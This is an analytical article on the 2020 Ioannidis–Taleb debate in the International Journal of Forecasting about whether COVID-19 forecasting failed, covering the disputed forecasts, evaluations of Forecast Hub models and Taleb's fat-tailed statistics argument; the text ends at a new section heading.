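# The International Journal of Forecasting debate on whether COVID-19 forecasting failed

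## The exchange in the journal and the dispute over acting early

In June 2020 the International Institute of Forecasters, the society behind the *International Journal of Forecasting* (IJF), asked John Ioannidis and Nassim Taleb, two prominent critics of expert prediction, whether forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. Ioannidis is a professor of medicine and epidemiology at Stanford University, best known for his work on unreliable research findings. Taleb is a former trader who teaches risk engineering at New York University and wrote *The Black Swan*, a book about rare events with large consequences. Both said forecasting had failed. Ioannidis held that governments needed forecasts but had received bad ones, mostly too pessimistic, and that policies built on them did serious harm. Taleb held that nobody should base policy on a predicted death toll, because a pandemic can turn out far worse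 than any central estimate, and that governments should have moved to stop the spread at once.

By mid-June COVID-19 had killed about 450,000 people, and governments had closed schools and businesses partly because of epidemic models. If the models were wrong, the closures might have been a mistake too. Much of the exchange is therefore about decisions rather than forecasts.

Pierre Pinson of the Technical University of Denmark and Spyros Makridakis of the University of Nicosia organised the exchange. They explained the format in the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020): each side would write a blog post, and the institute would release the two together. Both posts are dated 11 June 2020. Taleb wrote his alone (Taleb, 2020), and Ioannidis wrote his with the statisticians Sally Cripps of Sydney and Martin Tanner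 of Northwestern (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020). Each side then read the other's post and expanded its own into an opinion paper, with drafts following on 25 June and final versions on 3 August. The finished papers are *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) and *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020). They appeared in print only in 2022, in issue 38(2) of the journal, with a three-page introduction, *Pandemics and forecasting* (Pinson and Makridakis, 2020).

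A second exchange began when Taleb, in an aside, dismissed "superforecasting" as a "masquerade". Superforecasting is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's programme of finding accurate forecasters through scored contests. Tetlock's group objected in the journal, and Taleb, Richman and colleagues replied in *The Probability Conflation* (2023).

### Forecasts and projections

A point forecast is a single predicted number, such as 60,000 deaths by August, with no statement of uncertainty. A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, so a reader can look up the chance of 200,000 deaths as well as the most likely figure. A scenario projection is a calculation of what would happen if stated assumptions held, for example if nobody changed their behaviour. Many of the disputed numbers came from SIR models, which simulate how people move between three groups, the susceptible,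 the infected and the removed (recovered or dead).

People easily mistake a projection for a forecast. In the summer of 2020 Anthony Fauci, an infectious-disease adviser to the US government, warned that the country could reach 100,000 cases a day. Taleb and colleagues treat this as a warning of what might happen if nobody acted. They think it should not be scored for accuracy, because if people respond by changing their behavior, cases never reach that number and the warning has worked. Ioannidis and colleagues mention the same figure as a prediction that might already be too low.

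### The STAT op-ed

The dispute over acting early goes back to *A fiasco in the making* (Ioannidis, 2020), published on 17 March 2020 in STAT, a health news site. Ioannidis argued that governments were making enormous decisions with almost no idea how many people had the virus. He said countries were mainly testing the severely ill, which made the official fatality rate of 3.4% meaningless, and might be undercounting infections by a factor of three or 300. He asked for regular tests on random samples of the population to show how common the infection was and how fast it was growing.

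In the op-ed, Ioannidis used the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*, the one closed population with full testing, to show how little anyone knew. Seven of about 700 infected people had died. Adjusting for the difference in age between the elderly passengers and the US population gave a fatality rate of 0.125%, and he put the plausible range at 0.05% to 1% to allow for the tiny sample and other unknowns. He calculated that if 1% of Americans caught the virus and 0.3% of those died, the country would lose about 10,000 people, too few to notice in an ordinary flu season. If 60% of the world caught it and 1% of those died, more than 40 million would die. The later IJF paper sets these two figures side by side, although the first is for the United States and the second for the whole world. The pessimistic assumptions applied to the United States alone give about 2 million deaths.

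Taleb read the op-ed as advice to wait for more evidence before acting. Ioannidis and colleagues called this an obvious distortion and claimed that the op-ed says exactly the opposite. They wrote that an immediate lockdown certainly made sense while tens of millions of deaths were possible. They wanted better data to judge later whether to prolong it.

Neither description fits the text very well. Ioannidis did not advise governments to do nothing, and he allowed that short lockdowns "may be bearable". But he also complained in the op-ed that worst-case reasoning leads to extreme measures that are not known to work. Its best-remembered image compares locking down the world, if the fatality rate were at the bottom of the range, to an elephant jumping off a cliff to get away from a house cat. A reader in March could fairly have taken that as advice against lockdown.

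The better evidence for Ioannidis comes from interviews that he and his colleagues list in their June draft. On 22 March he told a Greek website that strict measures were necessary because control of the epidemic seemed to be lost. In an interview two days later, he accepted near-lockdown in California while the data came in, and *Der Spiegel* printed similar remarks on 1 April. So Ioannidis publicly supported the first lockdowns, though all three statements came after the op-ed.

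There is a parallel dispute about the 10,000. Critics took it for a prediction. In a passage that the critics at Science-Based Medicine quote, Ioannidis answered that it was an "overtly optimistic" extreme, paired with an equally pessimistic one to show the size of the uncertainty. It was indeed a conditional calculation. But Ioannidis had called the 0.3% fatality rate behind it a "mid-range guess", and wrote of the 40 million that this was a scenario "which I do not espouse". The op-ed does not treat the two as equals. (Ioannidis did make a real prediction in April, which failed.)

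### The case for acting without data

Taleb, the complex-systems researcher Yaneer Bar-Yam and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo base their argument on the kind of event a pandemic is, without offering a rival estimate of the death toll. In their analysis, pandemic deaths follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are common enough to dominate the total and the average, so a few more weeks of ordinary case counts provide little information about the outcomes that matter most. They accuse Ioannidis of the "delay fallacy", an idea they take from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which is to argue that we should decide nothing now because we will know more later. They argue that waiting is harmful when the danger grows exponentially, because the cheap remedies only work at the start.

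Taleb and colleagues also respond to the complaint about bad data, arguing that uncertainty is a reason to be more careful. They compare it to doubting a pilot's skill, which would lead a passenger to get off the plane while that is still possible. They add that evidence about a rare disaster arrives only when the disaster does, so anyone who waits for it will take precautions too late.

Taleb and colleagues also object to a comparison that Ioannidis had published with other co-authors. It found that for people under 65, the average daily risk of dying from COVID-19 in 17 of 24 hard-hit places was about the same as the risk of driving between 13 and 101 miles a day. Taleb and colleagues dispute the calculation, but their main objection would stand even if it were correct. They argue that a risk that looks small for each person may still be enormous for a population when the disease is contagious.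 One driver's death does not make another's more likely, so the yearly total of road deaths stays fairly steady. An infected person infects others, who infect others again, and the deaths multiply. If a thousand more people than usual die in one place, the cause is almost certainly the epidemic, because car crashes do not happen in clusters of a thousand.

Taleb and colleagues argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is unsuited to pandemics because pandemics risk ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. The analysis weights each outcome by its probability and compares the averages, which is sensible for someone who can take a loss and play again. In Russian roulette, a player who loses cannot play again. With one chance in six of dying per round, about 16% of players survive ten rounds, whatever the prize. Taleb and colleagues add that the average does not exist for some fat-tailed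 quantities. Where ruin is possible, they reverse the burden of proof and ask for "evidence of no harm" instead of evidence of harm. This is a form of the precautionary principle, under which people must show that a potentially ruinous activity is safe before it is allowed. They confine the rule to systemic risks that multiply, and concede that some claims about risk are frivolous.

They also do not accept that caution was the expensive option. Sweden imposed no lockdown, but its restaurants still lost a large share of their customers because people chose to stay away, so one cannot blame government orders for the whole economic loss. Taleb and Bar-Yam had also called for early measures in January 2020, arguing that prevention costs far less than cure.

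The roulette comparison is strongest for that month, when nobody could rule out a much deadlier virus. Ioannidis's side focused its reply on June, when several months of data had made the comparison weaker.

### What precaution costs

Ioannidis and colleagues replied mainly that the benefits of a precaution must be weighed against its burden. Seat belts cost next to nothing and prevent about half of serious injuries and deaths. They compared seat belts to handwashing and masks. In earlier randomised trials, handwashing reduced the odds of catching influenza by 38% and masks by 47%, although the mask result was not statistically significant. They compared a long, strict lockdown to a ban on all commuting. Taleb had also used fire insurance as an analogy, and they replied that insurance makes sense only while the premium is lower than the value of the house.

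Ioannidis and colleagues treat Taleb's example of the Dutch sea defences the same way. Taleb thinks pandemic policy should follow the Dutch, who build for extreme water levels rather than average ones. Ioannidis and colleagues reply that the Dutch aim to protect densely populated areas against a flood expected once in 10,000 years, and accept that a rarer one could drown them next week. They say a prolonged lockdown is more like asking the Dutch to emigrate than building a higher dyke. In response to the analogy of the doubtful pilot, they point out in their draft that New York was already in the air. They argue that jumping out is dangerous too, and that a sensible passenger would first ask the flight attendant about the pilot and check the parachute for holes.

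Their hardest question to Taleb follows from the example of the dykes. There is no single worst case, because more extreme outcomes always lie further out on the distribution. Should a government prepare for something with a 0.1% chance, or 0.001%, or one in a hundred trillion, and what harm should it accept in return? Dutch engineers can answer because somebody picked the 10,000-year standard, but Taleb and colleagues propose no equivalent for pandemics. Tetlock's group later made the related point that extreme caution rests on unstated judgements of probability.

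Ioannidis and his colleagues also argue that anyone who plans for the worst the virus might do should plan for the worst the countermeasures might do. They cite an estimate that prolonged lockdown could cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths between 2020 and 2025, and warn that measles could return where vaccination stops. This is a fair demand, and it is awkward for Taleb because tuberculosis and measles are also contagious, so he cannot dismiss them as risks that add up rather than multiply. However, the 1.4 million figure is itself the kind of projection that Ioannidis and his colleagues distrust for COVID-19.

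Their fullest example is the preparation of hospitals. Models in March had suggested that New York might need up to 140,000 beds, several times what it turned out to use, and getting ready for that sounds like plain prudence. The June draft lists what went wrong:

- Hospitals postponed elective procedures, so cancer treatment came late and screening programmes stopped.
- To free beds, New York sent COVID-19 patients to nursing homes, among the people most likely to die of the disease. The Associated Press counted more than 4,500 such patients.
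- Officials warned that hospitals would probably be overwhelmed, and people with heart attacks stayed at home.
- Most hospitals saw no great wave, lost income and laid off staff, which left them less ready for the next crisis.

Ioannidis and colleagues give no total for the resulting deaths and say only that the nursing-home transfers may have contributed massively. The transfers are also an odd example of precaution, because someone worried about risks that multiply would forbid moving contagious patients into a building full of frail people.

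It is harder to say what caused the harm to patients who went untreated. One side blames excessive preparation. Taleb and colleagues blame letting the virus spread, and note that in Lombardy and New York City the rush of COVID-19 cases displaced other patients, many of them in critical condition. Dividing the harm between the two causes would require knowing how many patients the hospitals would have received under looser rules, which nobody could observe.

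### Common ground

The two papers nearly agree on what to do in the first weeks of a pandemic. Ioannidis and colleagues accept "better-safe-than-sorry" measures as legitimate until scientists know how widespread and how lethal a new pathogen is. Taleb and colleagues dislike lockdowns, which they blame on the earlier failure to monitor borders and quarantine travellers. They think lockdowns can help temporarily, especially at the very beginning, but do lasting damage and take away too much personal freedom. They would rather stop superspreading events, quarantine people arriving from far away and use cheap tools such as masks. Ioannidis and colleagues also want masks in suitable settings, fewer mass gatherings and less unnecessary travel, along with intensive testing and strict protection of nursing homes.

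Both sides distrust single-number forecasts. Ioannidis and colleagues write that serious modellers never summarise a skewed distribution with one figure, and they ask for full predictive distributions that modellers keep checking against results. The statistician Andrew Gelman commented on the first posts within a week. In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), he agreed with Taleb that point forecasts are close to useless and added that distributional ones are really hard. A commenter there reasonably complained that Taleb had not named any influential group that issued a bare point forecast. Taleb and colleagues thought Gelman was too generous, because a distribution built from past observations leaves out extremes that have not happened yet.

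The two sides disagree about how long the early phase lasts. Ioannidis and colleagues argue that as data accumulate, ordinary statistics become useful again, and governments should then drop the exaggerated forecasts. Taleb and colleagues say the tail risk stays the same whatever we learn, and they compare relaxing after a mild stretch to cutting safety checks because few planes have crashed lately. This seems too strong for a virus already under study, because surveys can measure how deadly it is, though Taleb and colleagues are right that viruses mutate.

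### How others read the debate

Pinson and Makridakis, the organisers, did not side with either Taleb or Ioannidis. Their conclusions appear in the International Institute of Forecasters' *Pandemics and Forecasting* (2020), a press release of 7 July that opens in the same way as their journal introduction. They found the two positions closer than they first seem, since both men want rigorous science and a proper account of uncertainty. In their view, the main difference is that Taleb lets the nature of pandemics decide the response, while Ioannidis wants to use whatever the data can offer, for instance to target lockdowns by place, time and age group. They asked everyone to "stop the blame game" and collect lessons for later pandemics.

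In *How to Handle Reasonable Scientific Disagreement*, Antiochou and Psillos (2022), two philosophers of science in Athens, doubt that the debate was really about forecasts, noting that both men took the failure of forecasting for granted. They argue that the rest can be read as a dispute about method, over whether to study the tails or the whole distribution, or about values, over which harms a society should fear more. Under so much uncertainty, they argue, both readings have equal support. They class the debate as a reasonable scientific disagreement because each side takes account of the evidence, answers criticism and accepts common standards such as peer review. In their view, this separates it from misinformation, even though values influence both sides.

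Antiochou and Psillos are severe about Taleb's analogies. People know roughly how dangerous hurricanes, car crashes and fires are and what prevention costs. In 2020 nobody knew either about COVID-19, so the comparisons are persuasive but prove little. The same criticism applies to Ioannidis's replies, although Antiochou and Psillos do not press it, because nobody knew whether a long lockdown would do more harm than it prevented. They are also a little inconsistent about Ioannidis's op-ed. They agree that Taleb misrepresented it, yet they themselves summarize Ioannidis as wanting better data before restrictive measures begin, which is the reading he rejects.

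Antiochou and Psillos expect disagreements of this kind to shrink as evidence comes in. That is plausible for disagreements about the fatality rate, but less plausible for disagreements about how many delayed operations to accept in exchange for protection against a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe. They argue that scientists don't have the authority to settle trade-offs like that, and that the public should have a say in them, or at least give its consent.

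## Pandemic forecasts compared with what happened

Of the two sides, only Ioannidis and colleagues listed forecasts and checked them against outcomes. They took most of their examples from American news coverage in the spring of 2020.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds needed in New York (March) | up to 140,000 | 18,569 patients on 10 April |
| Hospital beds needed in Tennessee (early April) | 15,500 | 1,232 |
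| Deaths after Georgia's reopening (24 April) | over 23,000 | 896 in one month |
| US deaths per day on 1 June (federal projection, 4 May) | about 3,000 | 731 |
| US cases per day at the end of May (same projection) | about 200,000 | 20,724 |
| Total US deaths by the end of June if states reopened (3 May) | 350,000 | 122,700 |
| Total US deaths in September (Ashish Jha, 10 June) | over 200,000 | left open |

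The New York figure came from Governor Andrew Cuomo, who also expected to need as many as 40,000 intensive-care units with ventilators. On 10 April the state was using 4,908 intensive-care beds, and the number had begun to fall. In one place, the June draft by Ioannidis and colleagues mistakenly described the 140,000 as intensive-care beds. The journal version corrects this.

A whole season is hard to predict, so failures over a few days or weeks are more worrying. Ioannidis and colleagues checked four models that predicted the next day's deaths in each US state. One came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, whose forecasts greatly influenced officials. In most states, fewer than 20% of the predictions came within 10% of the recorded number. The models also gave 95% prediction intervals, which should contain the outcome 95 times in 100,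 but only one model's intervals came close to doing so.

This test is harder to pass than it sounds, because deaths vary randomly from day to day. Suppose the expected number of deaths in a state is 25 a day and the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, as it would if deaths were independent random events. A forecaster who knew the true rate would be within 10% of the actual count only about 38% of the time. Late reporting makes the test even harder.

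That excuse is much weaker for New York, where hundreds of people died every day in early April. *A case study in model failure?* (2020), by Chin, Samia and colleagues including Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, examined four models' forecasts of the state's daily deaths between 25 March and 5 June. Only 10.2% of the forecasts fell within 10% of the actual count, whether they were for the next day or for much later. One model's prediction intervals contained the actual count about as often as they should, but its forecasts started on 16 April, after the major decisions. The actual count was itself uncertain, because the modellers had relied on three sources for daily deaths that differed substantially.

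Models also disagreed with each other. On 3 June, eight models on the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a site that collects forecasts from many teams, predicted US deaths for a week about three weeks later. Their central estimates ranged from 2,419 to 11,190, and their 95% intervals ran from under 100 to over 16,000. The June draft does not report the outcome, but the journal version gives an average of 516 deaths a day for that week, or about 3,600 in total, near the low end of the central estimates.

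### The causes they give

Ioannidis and colleagues name a dozen causes of failure, which concern data, assumptions, incentives and narrow aims.

Ioannidis and colleagues say the early data exaggerated how deadly the virus was and how fast it spread. Evidence on countermeasures was also thin, coming mainly from 43 American cities in the 1918 influenza pandemic, where restrictions seemed to reduce total deaths by 10–20%. A model from Imperial College London nevertheless predicted that restrictions would cut deaths about 25-fold, from 510,000 to 20,000. Ioannidis and colleagues think poor data may be unavoidable at the start of a pandemic, but that spending on data collection and cleaning would help later. The experience of one university hospital, described in *Navigating hospitals safely through the COVID-19 epidemic tide*, supports this view. Before the local epidemic began, the hospital's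 model predicted a need for 116 ward beds and 47 intensive-care beds, but the hospital used 66 and 34. The predictions became more precise once the modellers could use the hospital's own patient data.

Above all, they criticise the assumption that everyone mixes with everyone else at the same rate. Some people have far more contacts than others, and a model that ignores this can exaggerate how many will catch the virus before the epidemic dies down. They think more realistic models can fix that, and that sharing code would expose programming errors and results that change from one run to the next. In models with exponential terms, a small error in the inputs becomes a large error in the result, a problem they consider impossible to fix.

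Ioannidis and colleagues are more pessimistic about incentives, and think selective reporting will be very difficult to reduce. Modellers can adjust the inputs until the output matches what colleagues expect, and extreme forecasts may be more likely to be published. Disclosing methods would help, but Ioannidis and colleagues expect some subjectivity to remain. The models' narrow aims look easier to change. Most models counted COVID-19 deaths and ignored the victims' ages, other diseases and the economy. Ioannidis and colleagues recommend forming teams from several disciplines and measuring years of healthy life lost as well as deaths.

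### Problems with the list

The complaint about selective reporting applies to Ioannidis and colleagues' own tables. They chose failed forecasts and do not say how many others they looked at. The tables therefore show that some bad forecasts reached governors, but not how often forecasts failed. Every entry was also included because the forecast was, or seemed to be, too high, although the June draft shows elsewhere that the IHME's intensive-care forecasts of 31 March ended up too low for New York and New Jersey.

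Some entries do not compare a forecast with an outcome. The 1,232 beds for Tennessee are the same model's revised projection from a few days later. For Georgia, researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital had warned that lifting restrictions gradually over the next month "can result in over 23,000 deaths". The warning gave no period for the deaths, only for lifting the restrictions, so a count after one month may be an unfair test.

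Ioannidis and colleagues also use the hospital forecasts to argue that few hospitals ever came under strain, but New York's did. *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States* puts the state's peak demand at 8,380 intensive-care beds. The state's own figures give a much lower peak of 4,908, but either number is several times the estimated 718 beds available at the start.

The entry on Ashish Jha, then director of the Harvard Global Health Institute, does not belong in the table. On 10 June, Jha said that 800 to 1,000 Americans were dying each day and that, even without an increase, the country would pass 200,000 deaths in September. Daily deaths then fell, so Ioannidis and colleagues treated the forecast as a failure. In the journal version, they acknowledge that deaths rose again and leave the September total to be filled in. According to *The Toll of COVID 19* (2020), an editorial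 in *JAMA*, unofficial tallies had passed 200,000 by 22 September. About 900 people died per day between the end of June and that date, so Jha was right about the total, the month and the daily rate.

The evidence from earlier epidemics also only partly supports Ioannidis and colleagues. Modellers expected swine flu to kill between 3,100 and 65,000 people in Britain, but it killed 457, so that forecast was clearly wrong. For mad cow disease, predictions ran from 50 to 150,000 human deaths. The eventual number fell within that range, near the bottom, but the range was too wide to be much use.

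### Forecasts that change the outcome

Several of the listed forecasts were scenario projections, which are harder to score. Suppose a model projects a million deaths if nobody changes their behaviour, but the government closes schools, people stay at home, and 50,000 die. The low toll does not prove the model wrong, because people did change their behaviour. The forecast may even have caused the low toll by frightening people, which would make it self-defeating. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* defends the early worst-case projections on the grounds that modellers had calculated them for a world without interventions.

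This defence would excuse any overestimate, because nobody can observe the spring of 2020 without restrictions to see how much of the gap came from people's response and how much from a bad model. Ioannidis and colleagues call it the "worst nightmare" that scientists might credit lockdowns with the whole difference. But to call the no-action projections wrong, they must assume that restrictions did fairly little, and their main evidence is the 1918 data, whose quality they themselves question. They had similar difficulty judging the effect of reopening. One model had predicted 233,000 extra deaths from reopening by the end of June. They put the actual number at zero in their June draft but at 5,700 in the journal version, where they concede that reopening may not have caused those deaths.

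A projection is easier to judge when its condition was met. Georgia reopened, so a continued lockdown cannot explain why deaths in the first month stayed so far below the projected 23,000, though people's voluntary caution may explain part of the gap.

Forecasters can also predict a number for each condition in advance. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, researchers asked experts on 27 April to predict Georgia's cases in mid-May twice, once assuming the state continued to reopen and once assuming it did not. Researchers can later score only the prediction whose assumption matches what the state did.

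Fauci's warning of 100,000 cases a day can also be compared with what happened, although Taleb and colleagues would not score it for accuracy. Ioannidis and colleagues thought the number might be too low because true infections were probably more than ten times the 50,000 or so cases reported each day in early July. Reported cases fell in late summer, which is consistent with the warning having worked, but they passed 100,000 a day in early November and were above 200,000 by January 2021. If the warning changed anyone's behaviour, it delayed the rise to 100,000 by a few months at most.

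### The prediction of 40,000 deaths

Ioannidis's own forecast was much too low. On 9 April 2020, CNN and the *Washington Post* quoted his "informed estimate" that COVID-19 would cause fewer than 40,000 deaths in the United States "this season". By that day 21,993 Americans had died, according to Science-Based Medicine, and by 17 April 39,581 had. The toll was three times his predicted maximum by the end of June and eventually passed one million.

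Gelman pointed out in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that the first version of the paper, dated 11 June, listed other people's failures but left this one out. The draft of 25 June by Ioannidis and colleagues adds a box headed "a fool's confession". In it Ioannidis explains that he had talked to the journalist Fareed Zakaria mostly about the need for better data. Zakaria then sent him the sentence he planned to use, and Ioannidis "sadly behaved like an expert and endorsed it". He adds that journalists and the public want certainty even when there is none. The quote gave an upper limit without a probability, so readers could not tell whether he thought the outcome was 60% or 99% likely to stay below it.

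He also explains that he had not allowed for weekend delays in reporting and did not know that hospitals were sending COVID-19 patients to nursing homes on a large scale. He writes that he would have raised the number several-fold if he had known this. He had spent weeks trying to publish an article about the danger to nursing homes and hospitals, but three medical journals and five news outlets turned it down.

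Another of his reasons is less convincing. He says a new case definition added deaths in which nobody had documented COVID-19. If that had inflated the count very much, official COVID-19 deaths should have exceeded the rise in deaths from all causes. But they accounted for only 67% of US deaths above the normal level between 1 March and 1 August 2020, according to VCU News' *Total deaths recorded during the pandemic far exceed those attributed*. Delayed medical care may explain some of the rest.

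Many experts in Britain made similar mistakes in the same week. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) surveyed 140 UK experts and 2,086 members of the public, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. Respondents answered four questions about where the pandemic would stand at the end of the year, giving for each a best estimate and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

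| Question | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome | Experts' ranges containing it | Public's ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 10 | 50 | 4.55 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

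If people had judged their uncertainty correctly, about 75% of the ranges would have contained the outcome. The experts were overconfident on every question, and the public was far more so. Even laypeople who did well on a numeracy test did worse than the experts. The experts' typical estimate of deaths was too low by a factor of 2.5, contrary to the impression that experts in early 2020 mainly exaggerated. Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts through social media, and only 19 were epidemiologists, so the survey does not measure how well government advisers would have done. Three of the four outcomes are estimates rather than counts.

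### Systematic evaluations

A fair test needs a full record of forecasts made in advance and scored by the same rule. The Forecast Hub made such a test possible, but it began collecting death forecasts only in April 2020 and case forecasts in July, too late to test the March projections.

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead. They used the weighted interval score, which rewards forecasts for being both precise and honest about uncertainty. For a prediction interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

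(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so the score rises by 40 points for each case by which the outcome falls outside the interval. If 120,000 cases occur, a forecast of 90,000 to 110,000 scores 420,000, with 20,000 for the width and 400,000 for the miss. A forecast of 70,000 to 130,000 scores 60,000, all for the width. The full score combines several such intervals with the error of the median, and lower is better.

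Lopez and colleagues compared the forecasts with a baseline model that repeats the latest week's cases and bases its uncertainty on past changes. Only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level, and 11 did nationally, although the abstract says that most forecasts did. The share of outcomes that fell within the 95% prediction intervals dropped below 50% while cases were growing in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, when a warning would have been most useful. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021.

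Ensembles, which combine several models, did best. The only entries at least as good as the baseline in every state were the Hub's own ensemble, which took the median of the submitted forecasts, and a combination of three machine-learning models. The team behind the second stopped submitting in June 2021, so its forecasts don't cover the Delta wave.

Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024) reached a harsher conclusion from the same archive in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*. They found that about two-thirds of the models did worse than the static baseline and about a third did worse than a straight line through recent cases. They also concluded that no type of model, including ensembles, was superior.

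The two studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. Chharia and colleagues looked only at forecasts four weeks ahead, the hardest in the set, and scored the central number by its average percentage error. If 100 cases occur, a forecast of zero has an error of 100% and a forecast of 400 has an error of 300%, so this measure favors forecasts that are too low. It also ignores the forecasts' intervals, which Lopez and colleagues scored as well. Much of the static baseline's success in their study came from its intervals, which were wider than those of most other models.

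The disagreement about ensembles is smaller than the abstracts suggest. Chharia and colleagues averaged all the ensembles together, including weak ones, while Lopez and colleagues scored each separately. Over the whole period, Chharia and colleagues found that ensembles had significantly lower errors than other types of model, but not significantly lower than the baselines. Ensembles ranked worst in the first wave and best in the second and fourth. Their comparison is also less even than that of Lopez and colleagues. For example, the model with the lowest error, 5%, covered only a short period in which cases never changed direction.

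Deaths should be easier to forecast than cases, because people test positive before they die and modellers can use the case reports. Lopez and colleagues report that death forecasts did do better, and most teams beat the baseline. But in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) compared 22 individual models' four-week-ahead forecasts of deaths in 2021 and found most of them worse than a naive baseline. The central estimates were often good, with a median bias of 14%, but the intervals were too narrow.

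Scoring also explains at least part of this difference. Colonna and colleagues scored each model's calibration, meaning whether outcomes fell into each part of its predicted distribution as often as it forecast, and multiplied that by a score for precision. The calibration score can vary by several orders of magnitude but the precision score only by a factor of about three, so an overconfident model does badly however good its central estimates are. The CDC's ensemble also performed well on this test. But death forecasts are less useful for deciding when to act, because deaths start to rise only after infections have been spreading for weeks.

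## The argument from fat-tailed distributions

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo argue that pandemic death tolls vary so widely that even a forecast that happens to come true proves nothing about the method behind it. A list of missed forecasts is therefore irrelevant to Taleb, who wrote in his first post that the forecasters "would have been wrong even if they got the prediction right".

### Averages under a fat tail

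In a fat-tailed distribution, the chance of an event falls slowly as its size increases. Among events larger than some size L, the chance that an event X exceeds x is roughly

P(X > x) ≈ (L/x)^α.

The tail exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. An event ten times larger is 100 times rarer if α is 2, but only about four times rarer if α is 0.62.

A point forecast of deaths is usually an estimate of the mean, the average over all possible outcomes. Statisticians estimate a mean from data by relying on the law of large numbers, under which the average of a sample approaches the true mean as observations accumulate. How quickly it does so depends on α.

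| α | Mean | Variance | Extra data needed to cut the typical error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 2 | finite | finite | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | finite | infinite | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.13 | finite | infinite | about 500 million times as much |
| 1 or less | infinite | infinite | no amount is enough |

When α is above 2, the variance (the spread around the mean) is finite, and the error in the average eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. When α is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite. Occasional huge observations distort the average, and the typical error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/n^(1 − 1/α). When α is 1 or below, there is no finite mean, and the average keeps climbing as larger events arrive.

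Taleb and colleagues give the example of a Pareto distribution, which follows the formula above exactly, with α of about 1.13. This is the "80/20" distribution, in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth. They say its average needs 10^14 observations to become as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution (the bell curve). They take the figure from Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). Taleb's earlier paper, *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018), says only that the requirement is more than a billion times the normal one, for nearly the same α. There have been only a few dozen pandemics in history, far too few to meet either requirement. Convergence can be slow even when the variance is finite. With α at 3, a Pareto distribution needs 543 observations to match 30 normal ones, and Taleb and colleagues suggest treating anything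 with α up to 2.5 as unforecastable in practice.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo would not be impressed by one correct forecast, because a single success is weak evidence of skill even for a thin-tailed quantity. For a fat-tailed one, they think a million observations can be as anecdotal as one.

A forecaster could predict the median when the mean doesn't exist, since the median exists for every α, but it is a poor measure of the danger. Taleb and colleagues give the example of a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve) where 85% of outcomes fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of it. A forecaster who always predicted the typical outcome would often look sensible but would leave out the rare cases that account for most of the deaths.

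### Small errors in the growth rate

Taleb and colleagues also explain how an epidemic could produce such a distribution. If cases grow at a continuous rate of 0.20 a day for 30 days, they multiply by e^6, or about 403. At 0.22 a day, they multiply by e^6.6, or about 735. A 10% error in the growth rate therefore produces an 82% error in the number of cases.

Uncertainty about the growth rate raises the expected number of cases, because errors in the two directions do not cancel out. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.18 or 0.22, cases multiply by about 221 or 735, which average 478. Using the average rate of 0.20 would give only 403.

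The fat tail comes from a further assumption. Let r be the total growth over the whole period, so that cases multiply by e^r, and suppose r follows an exponential distribution with rate λ. Then large values of r are exponentially rare:

P(r > s) = e^(−λs).

The multiplier exceeds x exactly when r exceeds ln x, so

P(e^r > x) = P(r > ln x) = e^(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ).

This is the fat-tailed formula with L = 1 and α = λ. The mean of r is 1/λ, so greater and more variable growth means a smaller α and a fatter tail. Taleb and colleagues simulate a million draws with λ = 1/2. The average r is 2, which would multiply cases by about seven, but the multiplier has an infinite mean and a single draw dominates the results.

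The conclusion depends heavily on the exponential distribution, which they assume and do not estimate from real epidemics. If r followed a bell curve instead, e^r would be lognormal, and its mean and variance would both be finite. The tail would still be long, but it would eventually become thinner than any power law. (A power law is a tail of the form given above.)

Forecasters can avoid some of the trouble by scoring the growth rate directly. In a doctoral thesis, Bosse (2024) proposes taking logarithms of forecasts and outcomes before scoring them. The gap between 403 and 735 then becomes 0.6, the daily error of 0.02 added up over 30 days. This is a fairer test of whether a modeller understood the epidemic, but a hospital that expected 403 patients still has to find beds for 735.

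### Seventy-two epidemics

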